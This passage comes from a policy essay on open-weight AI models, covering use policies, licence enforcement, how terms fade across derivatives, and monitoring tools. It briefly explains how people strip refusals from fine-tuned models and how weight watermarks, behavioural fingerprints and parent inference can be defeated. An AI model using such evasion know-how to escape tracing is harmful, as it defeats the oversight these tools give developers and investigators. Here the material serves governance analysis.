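Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy conflicts with a licence like Apache 2.0. The licence grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, and nobody has to accept further terms to receive them. It lists all the conditions for passing the work on, and none of them concerns how people use it. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but its policy bans explicit content, so a user who produced such content could argue that the licence allowed it. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail.

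A developer can avoid the conflict by writing its own licence. Meta made its use policy part of the Llama licence, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporated the Gemma policy by reference. Chae and colleagues want developers to share a licence based on Apache 2.0, with a use policy attached and wording better suited to models than to software. Sharing a licence would not settle whether it could be enforced against people who copy or modify a model.

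Both companies have since moved the other way. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and promised that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the same licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on Llama's terms. If either company publishes a use policy alongside its new licence, that policy will have the same weakness as Alibaba's. The share of popular models with an effective policy may well have fallen since January.

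### The open-source objection

Many programmers share Willison's dislike of licences like Llama's, which conflict with a principle of the open-source tradition. The Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use open-source AI for any purpose, and its older definition of open-source software forbids licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour. A licence would therefore fail the software definition whether it excluded arms makers or hospitals.

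The principle has practical benefits. A modern program may contain work by hundreds of people, and if each of them banned the uses they disliked, nobody could be sure which uses of the whole program were allowed. AI developers are starting to run into this problem. Klyman notes that it is unclear how to combine two use policies when someone merges two models or builds a system in which one model calls another. The principle also keeps an author's moral or commercial preferences from binding strangers. Fraud remains a crime even if the licence doesn't ban it.

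The comparison with software still has powerful supporters. AI News (2026) reported in July that two dozen companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Mozilla, had signed a letter urging American policymakers to protect open-weight models. The letter compared the current dispute to the one over open-source software in the 1980s.

Critics reply that powerful models differ from ordinary software. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that arguments for open-source software do not simply carry over to open weights, because nobody can recall released weights or keep their safeguards in place. Özcan and colleagues, who propose a tiered approach to release, also reject openness as a goal in itself.

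This reply is persuasive about whether to publish a model, but it is a much weaker argument for use restrictions. A licence clause will not stop someone who is willing to strip out a model's safeguards and commit a crime with it. If a model is too dangerous to publish without a use policy, adding one probably won't make publication acceptable.

The better argument for a use policy is that it can guide people who mean to obey the rules. Klyman expects most companies to comply with a policy because breaking it carries legal risk, and most individuals don't want to make prohibited content. A policy can therefore keep a careless clinic from relying on a model for diagnosis, even if it cannot stop fraudsters. But Klyman notes that cautious lawyers may steer their firms towards models without restrictions, which gives a developer that wants customers a reason to have no policy.

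OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition for AI "did not gain support", and favours measuring the openness of each component instead. But the main complaint about that definition concerned training data. The older principle of allowing any use seems to have more support, since Google and Meta have both just adopted a licence that satisfies it.

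### Developers writing the rules alone

Klyman's broadest criticism is that private firms set these norms by themselves. A large customer may negotiate looser terms, but an individual has to accept the policy as written or not use the model. No democratic process chose these companies to decide what people may do with a general-purpose technology. Klyman thinks the companies mainly want to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, which are not always the same as the risks to their users.

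The policies support this suspicion. Sixteen of the 30 developers forbade people to use their models to build a competing service, and another six banned using a model's output to train other models. These rules protect the developer's business and have no obvious connection to safety. Google also reserves the right to change its Gemma policy, so it could add a prohibition long after people have built products on the model.

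Open developers banned slightly more uses than closed ones, 24.5 on average compared with 20. One of several explanations Klyman suggests is that a developer gives up less by banning a use if it cannot enforce the ban against individual users. A long list of prohibitions is therefore poor evidence that a developer takes misuse seriously.

BigScience is a partial exception to Klyman's claim that developers write their policies without outsiders. Its volunteers produced the licence for BLOOM, though they were not a representative sample of the people the model might affect. Klyman also observes that publishing weights without restrictions can widen participation, because anyone who adapts the model can then choose their own rules. However, this gives no say to anyone who might be harmed.

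Developers do have one real advantage, which is that they know more than anyone else about what their own model can do. The question is whether somebody with a better claim to decide could make use of that knowledge. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Who writes the rules | Legitimacy | Expertise | Reach | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low | High on its own model | Its own models | Strong over its own service, weak over copies |
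| Licence drafters | Moderate if anyone can take part | High on legal wording | Any model whose developer adopts the licence | None of their own |
| Host | Low | Good on uploads and complaints | Everything on its platform | Can remove models and accounts |
| Standards body | Depends on who sits on it | High | Usually one country, unless others copy it | Little, unless a regulator backs it |
| Legislature | High in a democracy | Uneven | One jurisdiction | Strongest, through regulators and courts |
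| International body | Indirect, through governments | Often high | Potentially worldwide | Weak |
| Citizen panel | High if the selection is fair | Low at first, better after briefing | Depends on who adopts its rules | None of its own |

No candidate does well in every column. Those with the best claim to write the rules tend to know the least about particular models, and those with the widest reach have some of the weakest powers.

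### Licence drafters and hosts

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, let people use a model but list things they may not do with it. BLOOM and the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion both used one. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied how people wrote their own RAILs with an online tool the researchers had built. The tool puts ten mandatory clauses in every licence and offers fifteen optional ones. People created 308 licences with it between March 2024 and May 2025, and about half of those licences included clauses beyond the mandatory ten.

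They most often chose clauses against deception, breaking the law and malware. They seldom chose those on warfare, injury or death, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing a death. That view was reasonable for a small language model in 2024, but it would be a poor guide to writing rules for a model that could run a fleet of robots. The mandatory list would therefore need regular revision.

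McDuff and colleagues also looked at about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these licensed models, 12.1% had restrictions on behaviour, a figure that includes company licences such as Llama's, and 61.5% had an open-source licence. Developers that have tried restrictions do not always keep them. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

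The main advantage of RAILs is their common wording. Lawyers and researchers can debate a clause once, and thousands of small projects can then use it without hiring a lawyer. But each developer still decides whether to adopt the licence and which optional clauses to add, so RAILs improve how private rules are written more than they change who chooses them.

Common wording would also help hosts and cloud companies, which have to deal with every developer's policy at once. When Klyman compared the policies, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. A host could write a single policy using the strictest rule in each category, but then one developer's ban on political campaigning would apply to every other developer's models. Hosts have as little democratic authority as developers,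 but they can remove a listing, although Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their own policies across thousands of models.

### China's standards committee

A standards committee can represent more interests than a single company can, and China has gone furthest in using one. Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes the country's cybersecurity standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with specialist institutes, researchers and companies with guidance from the national internet regulator.

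TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) classifies risks and recommends technical and administrative responses. It calls for separate duties for model developers, service providers and users, and matches precautions to a system's setting, capability and scale of use. This approach is more discriminating than a flat list of banned uses, because the same model may need strict rules in a hospital and hardly any in a game.

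TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. It objects that the maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders can hardly inspect and users cannot adjust. It also makes the familiar complaints that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair the copies. The committee had begun to address open weights only a year earlier, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2025 version of the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, including the risk that criminals would use them to train malicious ones.

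According to its preface, the framework is meant to build a consensus on how to manage AI risks. It does not have the force of law, but the committee's standards can still shape what companies forbid. The committee's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks that providers must guard against, including content that subverts state power or endangers national security. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek had copied such prohibitions into their terms almost word for word.

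Those prohibitions show what can go wrong when experts write the rules on behalf of a state. Protecting people from fraud is uncontroversial, but a ban on undermining the socialist system protects the government from its critics. Foreign users of DeepSeek's service apparently had no part in writing that ban. The ban does not apply to the weights of R1, however, because the MIT licence contains no such clause.

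Standards bodies can be independent of government. McDuff and colleagues mention that IEEE, an international association of engineers, has recently published a standard for responsible AI licences, which could make the licences' wording more consistent. No regulator enforces the standard, so developers are free to ignore it.

### Legislatures and international bodies

An elected legislature has the best claim to ban a use outright, and a legal ban applies whatever the licence allows. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policy to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model, but does not specify what the policy must forbid. The Act does directly prohibit some practices, including, with narrow exceptions, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools. Alibaba's policy now contains a ban in almost the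 same words. The company, which is based in Hangzhou, appears to have adopted the European rule for its users everywhere, which suggests that a legislature can influence use policies well beyond its own borders.

Legislatures are slow, though, and cannot sensibly list every foolish use of a particular model. Not every lawful use needs a political decision, either. A developer that finds its model unreliable at calculating drug doses should be able to say so in its policy at once.

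International bodies could in principle write one set of rules for models that spread across borders. TC260's framework expresses hope for a global agreement and gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. OpenUK reports that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, has been examining what openness in AI means. Since governments are still working out that definition, they are probably some way from agreeing on acceptable uses.

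### Asking the public

Most of the uses these policies prohibit need no new rule-maker, because nearly every country already punishes crimes such as fraud and child abuse. The hard choices are about uses that are legal but disputed, such as erotic writing, political campaigning and military planning. Expertise cannot settle these choices, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to allow. A panel of ordinary citizens is therefore a suitable group to decide them.

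The best-known experiment of this kind is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, used an online tool called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and agreed on most points.

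The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained a small version of Claude on it. The ideas in this constitution overlapped by about half with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The participants emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the staff did. The model trained on the participants' constitution did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the staff's version, and it showed less social bias.

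So members of the public can write workable principles, and their principles differ from a company's. But Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, removed some statements and turned the rest into training material, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Klyman counts the experiment among several efforts to broaden participation, and thinks these efforts have not given companies the legitimacy to make such rules.

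In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. In August 2025, it published the results of asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed some of the guidelines that conflicted with their answers.

All of these projects concerned the behaviour of a model, whereas a use policy governs the behaviour of people. This matters for open weights because anyone who fine-tunes a model can remove a principle chosen by the public as easily as one chosen by a company. A rule about what people may do still applies after fine-tuning, at least as a standard by which a court or a host can judge them.

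A panel for an open model could decide the disputed clauses of a draft policy, which is a smaller and more practical task than deciding how AI should behave. The developer would first give the panel the draft and the test results, and experts would brief the members on both. To give the panel's decisions some weight, the developer would promise beforehand to adopt them or publish its reasons for refusing. It would also have to put the final policy in the licence, where people who download the model can find it.

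Choosing panel members would be harder than it was for Anthropic. Americans could reasonably speak for many of Claude's users in 2023, but people in every country can download an open model. A rule on military use matters most to people who live where the fighting is, and few of them are likely to be the developer's customers or fellow citizens. The case for including them on the panel is stronger the more a model could do in a war.

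## Making the rules bind copies and modified versions

The rules have to bind people the developer never deals with, regardless of who writes the rules. Many users of a popular open model get it from someone who has already copied, compressed or fine-tuned it, and that person may have got it from someone else. Developers rely on licences to extend their use policies to all these users.

### How a restriction is meant to travel

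The method comes from open-source software and has four steps:

1. The developer owns the copyright in the weights, so nobody may copy them without its permission. It gives permission on condition that people follow the use policy.
2. Whoever downloads the model accepts the licence, usually by clicking a button.
3. The licence obliges that person to pass the same terms on with every copy or modified version. Google's licence for older Gemma models, which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, use as an example, required people to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.
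4. If someone breaks the terms, the developer sues for damages or asks a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop.

Copyright matters so much because, unlike a contract, it binds even people who never agreed to it. If a stranger copies a program and ignores its licence, the owner can sue for infringement. An American appeals court confirmed in 2008 that the conditions in an open-source software licence can be enforced this way.

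Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, concluded in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that the method probably fails for most open-weight AI models under American law.

### Copyright in weights

Copyright protects human expression. In March 2023, the US Copyright Office said it would not register work that a machine had produced without creative input from a human author. It compared someone who writes a prompt to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Weights are also a procedure for turning an input into an output, and American copyright law excludes procedures.

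One objection is that ordinary software, in the form a computer runs, is also a string of numbers that nobody can read, yet courts protect it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler produces those numbers from code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. Their reply is persuasive, though a court might give the engineers more credit for their choices.

A developer could instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. But developers seldom own that data, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The argument would also be awkward for companies defending themselves against authors and artists by denying that their models normally store copies of anyone's work. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to another program.

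No one can be sure until a court rules on the point. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. How a Chinese court would treat a licence from Moonshot or Z.ai is a separate question.

### Falling back on contract

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. American courts accept online terms fairly readily, as long as the user had reasonable notice of them. Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, meet this standard on their official download pages, where people must click to agree. But Henderson and Lemley also found Stable Diffusion available through a page that showed no terms, and people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. The developer might be able to sue the person who failed to pass the terms on, but it has no contract with people who got the model without agreeing to them.

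Even someone who clicked "agree" may have a defence, because federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and these can include contract claims. Courts disagree about when contract claims are pre-empted. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York was less willing to allow such claims in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaking its terms by copying transcriptions of songs that Genius did not own. In 2024, a judge in California rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts and sold the data, objecting that X was using mass-market terms to create a "private copyright system".

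The result would also depend on the clause. A ban on using a model to build a competing one is close to a ban on copying, so Henderson and Lemley expect it to fare worst, and competition law may also defeat it. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance because it protects privacy and does not restrict copying. The clauses that are easiest to justify to the public are therefore the most likely to survive. Unfortunately, Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce the bans on building competing models first.

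Hacking law is unlikely to help. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not commit a federal hacking offence merely by breaking the owner's rules. Removing a filter from a lawfully downloaded model looks like the same kind of misuse.

### Who has tried to enforce the terms

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over responsible-use terms. Closed developers had only suspended accounts. In 2023, Meta asked for unofficial copies of its first Llama model to be removed, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests.

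Stable Diffusion offered many possible test cases. Its licence has terms that would prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people had used the model to make them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that offered such images. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not need a licence or the developer's cooperation.

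Cost is a weak explanation for developers' reluctance to enforce their licences in court, since some are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a ruling could also hurt them. Many developers train their models on material from websites whose terms may forbid it. If a court upheld a developer's licence terms, the owners of those websites could use the ruling against developers. If it rejected them, every developer's licence would be weaker.

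### How often the terms survive

A developer that wanted to sue would need users to have received the licence terms. Several research groups have measured how often users receive them, mainly on Hugging Face, where a model's page can state both its licence and the model it was derived from.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, drawn from a collection of 1.86 million models. In 15% of the pairs, the child's licence differed from the parent's. These changes were mostly from restrictive terms, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive or open-source ones. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

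In the collection, 85% of child models kept their parent's licence. This is limited evidence that use restrictions carry over to modified versions, because over 60% of the licences were permissive, so many of those parents had no use restrictions to pass on.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, avoided this problem by starting only from models with use restrictions. Among 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories in October 2025, they found 1,916 such models, with 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A program checked each descendant's licence for use restrictions. It was about 95% accurate on a test set of 200 licences.

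The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59% of models still have them after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could work out from public records what terms applied to a model. They define the "governance horizon" as the generation at which this is impossible for at least 80% of models, and they put it at seven. Much of the loss happens immediately, as the terms could be worked out for only 38% of models one generation from the original. The share was sometimes above half over the next three generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. When the terms couldn't be worked out, it was usually because the licence information was missing. Xu and colleagues stress that legal obligations still apply after seven generations, although by then it is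 very hard to show that they exist.

Ordinary software seems to keep its licence terms better than AI models do. Xu and colleagues followed packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, starting from those under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay open. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average restrictiveness of the packages that depended on them fell to 0.42 within two steps, then roughly levelled off. A plausible explanation is that a software package lists the other packages it needs in machine-readable form, and each keeps its own licence, whereas a fine-tuned model incorporates its parent, and its maker has to restate the parent's terms by hand. The measurements for software and models are too different to compare precisely. If AI agents learn to produce new versions of models cheaply, family trees will probably get deeper, and more models will be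 too many generations from the original to keep its terms.

### From models to applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences one stage further, into the programs that use the models. They collected data on 1.6 million models and about 140,000 GitHub projects. For the final stage, they used 6,999 popular models and analyzed each project's code to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment.

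By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, which usually restricts use. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to compare licences. Jewitt and colleagues got 3.2% with the European Commission's rules. They consider 35.5% more accurate because the Commission's rules do not cover the use restrictions in AI licences, which is a fair point. But a project can load Llama by name without containing the weights. Anyone who runs it then has to get the model from elsewhere, perhaps from Meta's own page with Meta's terms, and the project's permissive licence may be meant to cover only its code. The 35.5% is therefore good evidence that programmers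 seldom repeat use restrictions, but weaker evidence that a third of these links are unlawful.

Programmers neglect even the light duties in permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three had common permissive licences, which require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Of the models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model came with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice.

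The audit's title refers to labelling something as free to use without the documents that make the label legally effective. Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who rely on such a label may have no valid permission. The warning applies to the weights only if copyright covers them. If Henderson and Lemley are right, nobody needs permission to use the weights, although permission may still be needed for datasets and code. Either way, people who do not pass on a short notice are unlikely to pass on a long list of prohibitions.

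### Heron's licence

In the invented fraud case, suppose the laboratory's licence for Heron had banned fraud and required everyone to pass the terms on. The anonymous adapter clicked "agree", removed the refusals and uploaded Heron-Free with an MIT label.

| Actor | Did it agree to Heron's licence? | What the laboratory could try |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Yes, under a false name | A claim for breach of contract, if it could find the adapter |
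| Host | Not when it accepted Heron-Free | A request to remove the model under the host's own rules |
| Firm | No, it saw only the MIT label | A copyright claim, if weights have copyright |
| Customer | No, only to the firm's terms | Almost nothing, since the customer never had the weights |

The chain of promises breaks at the adapter, who made a promise but cannot be found, while the firm that has an address and a bank account never promised anything. The chain would also have broken if an honest adapter had forgotten to copy the licence.

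Even for the copyright claim, the laboratory would have to prove that Heron-Free came from Heron. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that compares two sets of weights and distinguishes fine-tuned descendants from independently trained models. The test cannot show which of two related models came first or who owns them, so the laboratory would also need dated release records.

Suppose instead that the firm had downloaded Heron from the official page, clicked "agree" under its own name and removed the refusals itself. The laboratory would know whom to sue and could prove that the firm had accepted the licence. It would still struggle to win damages, because the bank's customers, not the laboratory, lost the money. An injunction shutting down the service would be more useful, but the victims probably could not seek one because they were not party to the licence. A licence makes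 the developer the forum, Bovens's term for the body to which an actor must answer, but does not require the developer to enforce it.

### Repairing the chain

A gated download requires people to identify themselves and accept the terms before they receive the weights. If the developer records the account, the date and the exact version of the terms, it can later prove consent. The gate secures only the first downloader's agreement, and only if that person gives their real name. A host could extend the gate by showing the parent model's terms to everyone who downloads a declared derivative. The firm would then have seen Heron's terms, provided the adapter had declared that Heron-Free was derived from Heron. Gates also end anonymous access and may put off programmers who prefer permissive licences.

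Standard, machine-readable terms would help honest adapters avoid losing a licence by accident. Developers now publish licences as plain text, Markdown or Word files, often named just "LICENSE". McDuff and colleagues' online tool gives each licence a unique identifier and records which version of the template it used. Xu and colleagues propose going further by embedding the chain of licences in the weights or having hosts keep a register of which model came from which. They acknowledge that these techniques are at an early stage. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin might also be able to strip out the record or stay off the register.

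Hosts could also stop accepting models without a licence. Xu and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this:

- **Inheritance:** the host copies a licence from the model's ancestors. The governance horizon did not move at all while the host reached fewer than half of the models that lacked one, because many family trees contain no licence to copy.
- **Mandatory declaration:** every model the host reaches must have a licence, and the host treats the model as restricted if there is nothing to inherit. The horizon moved from seven generations to an average of 8.5 when the host reached half of these models, and to about 20 when it reached three quarters.

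Mandatory declaration does better partly because it assigns restrictions to models whose makers may never have wanted any. An auditor would find restrictions stated on more pages, but they would not always be correct.

Software can check licences for conflicts automatically. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec, which looks for cases where one licence requires what another forbids, then suggests a licence that would satisfy both. It found at least one such licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Changing the licence cannot fix every conflict. For example, a company that has built a commercial product on a non-commercial model needs a different model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a similar check that compares each licence with the next along a model's whole ancestry.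 It would flag problems such as a model that has a descendant under different terms even though its licence forbids modified versions.

Such programs catch paperwork errors if the licence labels they rely on are correct, but they cannot detect whether someone is using a properly labelled model for fraud. McDuff and colleagues consider tools for tracking that kind of breach "severely lacking" and suggest a public channel for complaints as a partial solution.

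### Statute in place of contract

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. This would repair more of the chain than any other remedy, because a statute applies to people who never agreed to any terms, it does not depend on copyright, and a public authority can enforce it when the developer would prefer not to. In the Heron case, a statute could reach both the firm and the customer.

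People who modify a model anonymously are as hard to find under a statute as under a contract. In the United States, a statute also cannot prohibit everything that a contract can, because the First Amendment protects some hate speech and disinformation from government bans. Henderson and Lemley are generally suspicious of rules that companies impose on the public, but they see this limit as one reason narrow responsible-use terms should be enforceable.

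Legislators can lose some of these advantages by making a statute work through licences. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires certain developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content. Developers must also require licensees to preserve the labels, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. The licensee must then stop using the system. But someone who got a copy from a third party may not be a licensee, and the developer may never learn what that person did. A direct ban on disabling the labels would at least apply to everyone in California.

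### What licences still do

Licences still have some force over known companies with legal departments and customers. These companies are more likely to download a model from the official source, in which case they have agreed to the terms and the developer can find them. Henderson and Lemley think corporate users may comply just to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, even if they might win it. They also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan finding that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law would not enforce it. A large customer could sign a negotiated agreement, which would probably be stronger than click-through terms. The judge in X's case distinguished contracts between two sophisticated parties from terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

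This respect for contracts can also do harm. The licence for Llama 3.2 prohibited people from circumventing the model's safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. Such a clause might deter a careful researcher from testing how easily the safeguards can be removed, while a criminal would ignore it. Any developer that keeps the clause should exempt independent testing.

Licence clauses would also be easier to enforce if they required actions a company can prove it took. Henderson and Lemley expect vague restrictions to face more challenges than specific ones. A licence could require a company to retest the safeguards after fine-tuning, keep logs and report serious incidents, much the same duties that adapters and deployers should have anyway. A court could check whether a company kept logs far more easily than it could decide whether a use was "harmful".

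The developer's most practical sanction may be to refuse a company technical support, early access and any later model that it does not release openly, which it can do without going to court. This threat would become more serious as models improved and businesses came to depend on the next version, but it would not deter someone satisfied with the copy they already had.

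## Monitoring a model after its weights are public

A developer can deny support or early access to a company that breaks the model's licence, but it must first learn of the breach. It has no logs from private copies, so it depends on what other people publish, notice or report.

Outsiders can still observe much of what happens to a model after its weights are public. Anyone can browse the modified versions on public hosts, read their descriptions and test them. Researchers can also test services that run open models for paying customers. Some incidents reach the police or the press, and investigators can sometimes trace an output to the model that produced it. Hosts also publish download counts, but these are a poor measure of use because one download can serve a company with a million customers, and an automated system may download the same file every day without ever running it.

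Outsiders cannot see a copy of a model on a private machine unless the owner publishes something or causes an incident that others notice, or someone searches the machine. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence. For example, if a closed developer catches criminals using its model for a new kind of fraud, other criminals are probably trying the same with open models. They accept that this evidence does not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

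*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes AI of every kind difficult to monitor. The report, which the US standards agency NIST published as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Many of the other difficulties also affect closed models. There are no agreed standards for what to measure, qualified staff are scarce, and developers often learn how a business uses their model only if the business tells them. The report collects opinions and does not measure how often monitoring fails, but it is a useful warning against assuming that developers of closed models know everything that happens to their models.

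### Safety cards

The simplest aid to monitoring is a document that travels with the model. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to supplement the usual model card, whose safety section often contains little more than a warning that the model may produce harmful content. Their template asks for facts that somebody else could check:

- **Heritage:** which models this one derives from, including any whose answers its developer used as training data.
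- **Safety training:** what the developer did to make the model refuse harmful requests, and whether people or another AI model judged the results.
- **Observed behaviour:** how often the model refuses harmful requests when a user asks directly, rephrases, invents a fictional setting or escalates over several messages.
- **Tampering:** the least effort that removed the safeguards in the developer's own tests, and the method that worked best.
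- **Gaps:** known failures, and anything the developer did not test.

The heritage section covers copied weights and also training on an older model's answers. A new model trained on those answers may pick up the older one's blind spots without sharing any of its weights. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because people who download the new model cannot tell where its behaviour came from.

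The card also carries a notice that the results apply only to the exact version tested, and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card. The adapter who made Heron more polite would have had to repeat the refusal tests, or at least admit to skipping them.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that the readers of safety cards are technically capable. That is true of a bank's engineers but less so of a hobbyist, and the full template has well over a hundred fields. A short set of compulsory fields would probably work better for small adapters. These could cover the parent model, what changed, the refusal results before and after, and a contact address.

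Nobody has yet shown that safety cards reduce misuse, and Chae and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. Cards may also disappear, as licences do, when people copy and modify models. As one remedy, Chae and colleagues suggest a cryptographic signature, which would prove who wrote a card and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the card was true.

### Tracing a model or its output

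When the card is missing or false, investigators have to look for evidence in the model itself. The main techniques work as follows:

| Technique | How it works | What an investigator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Software computes a short code from the exact contents of a file | The file | Changing a single weight changes the code |
| Parent inference | Software compares two models' weights, since fine-tuning usually leaves a derivative close to its parent | Both sets of weights | It misses a model that learned only from another's answers |
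| Weight watermark | The developer hides a pattern in the weights | The weights and the secret pattern | Further training or editing can erase the pattern |
| Behavioural fingerprint | The developer trains the model to give a prearranged answer to a secret prompt | Access to a service that runs the model | Further training can remove the answer, and a filter can block it |
| Output watermark | The model favours certain words or pixels, which leaves a statistical pattern | Enough output, and a detector | The user can rewrite the text, or alter the model so that it leaves no pattern |

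A behavioural fingerprint would suit the Heron case best if the firm refused to hand over its files, because an investigator could send the secret prompt as an ordinary customer. But once the prompt became public, other people could train their copies of the model to stop giving the identifying answer.

Output watermarks are much weaker for open models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open model locally can skip the step that adds the watermark, and can fine-tune or edit the weights to remove a watermark built into them. Many harmful outputs would carry no usable mark anyway. For example, the commands an intruder types into a hospital's network are probably too short and constrained to contain a detectable pattern.

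Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat parent inference and weight watermarks "with some effort", but give no failure rates. A single rate would be difficult to interpret because it would depend on how hard someone had tried to hide the model's origin. These techniques work best on people who are careless or honest, and make anonymous misuse somewhat harder for everyone else.

Parent tests can also produce false matches. If a test identified the wrong parent for 1% of models, it would make 20,000 errors on a host with two million models, about the number on Hugging Face in late 2025. A match should therefore prompt an investigation, but should not be enough on its own to remove a model or accuse its maker.

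### Registers of derivatives

A register would put these clues in one place. It could list each public model's file hash, declared parent, date, uploader account and safety card. Tse and colleagues cite a proposal for a searchable atlas of all public models, which would let people find derivatives and predict missing details from related models. Inferring a model's parent could fill in some of the details that uploaders leave out.

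The most practical benefit of a register would be warning people about flaws. Many applications may depend on a few base models, so Tse and colleagues expect one unresolved flaw to cause failures in many places at once. If someone found a flaw in Heron, a host with a good register could alert the maker of every known derivative the same day. Without a register, the laboratory could only post a notice on its own page and hope that people who had adapted the model saw it.

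A register would not cover private copies, and it would create privacy risks. A public list of real names could expose people who build models for political satire or research into extremism. The host could keep verified identities private and publish only pseudonyms. It might require verification only for derivatives of the most capable models, since a hobbyist's recipe-writing model doesn't warrant an identity check.

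### Reporting incidents

An incident report describes harm that occurred or nearly occurred. Several public databases collect these reports, including those of the OECD, Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Rao and colleagues, each database has its own criteria and no central body takes reports. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that monitoring relies heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic incidents.

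Drawing conclusions from the number of reports is risky because nobody knows how many people use a given open model. A rise in reports could mean that the model has become more harmful, or that it has more users or more journalists writing about it. Some harms may never appear as incidents. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a database could record harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual would notice it.

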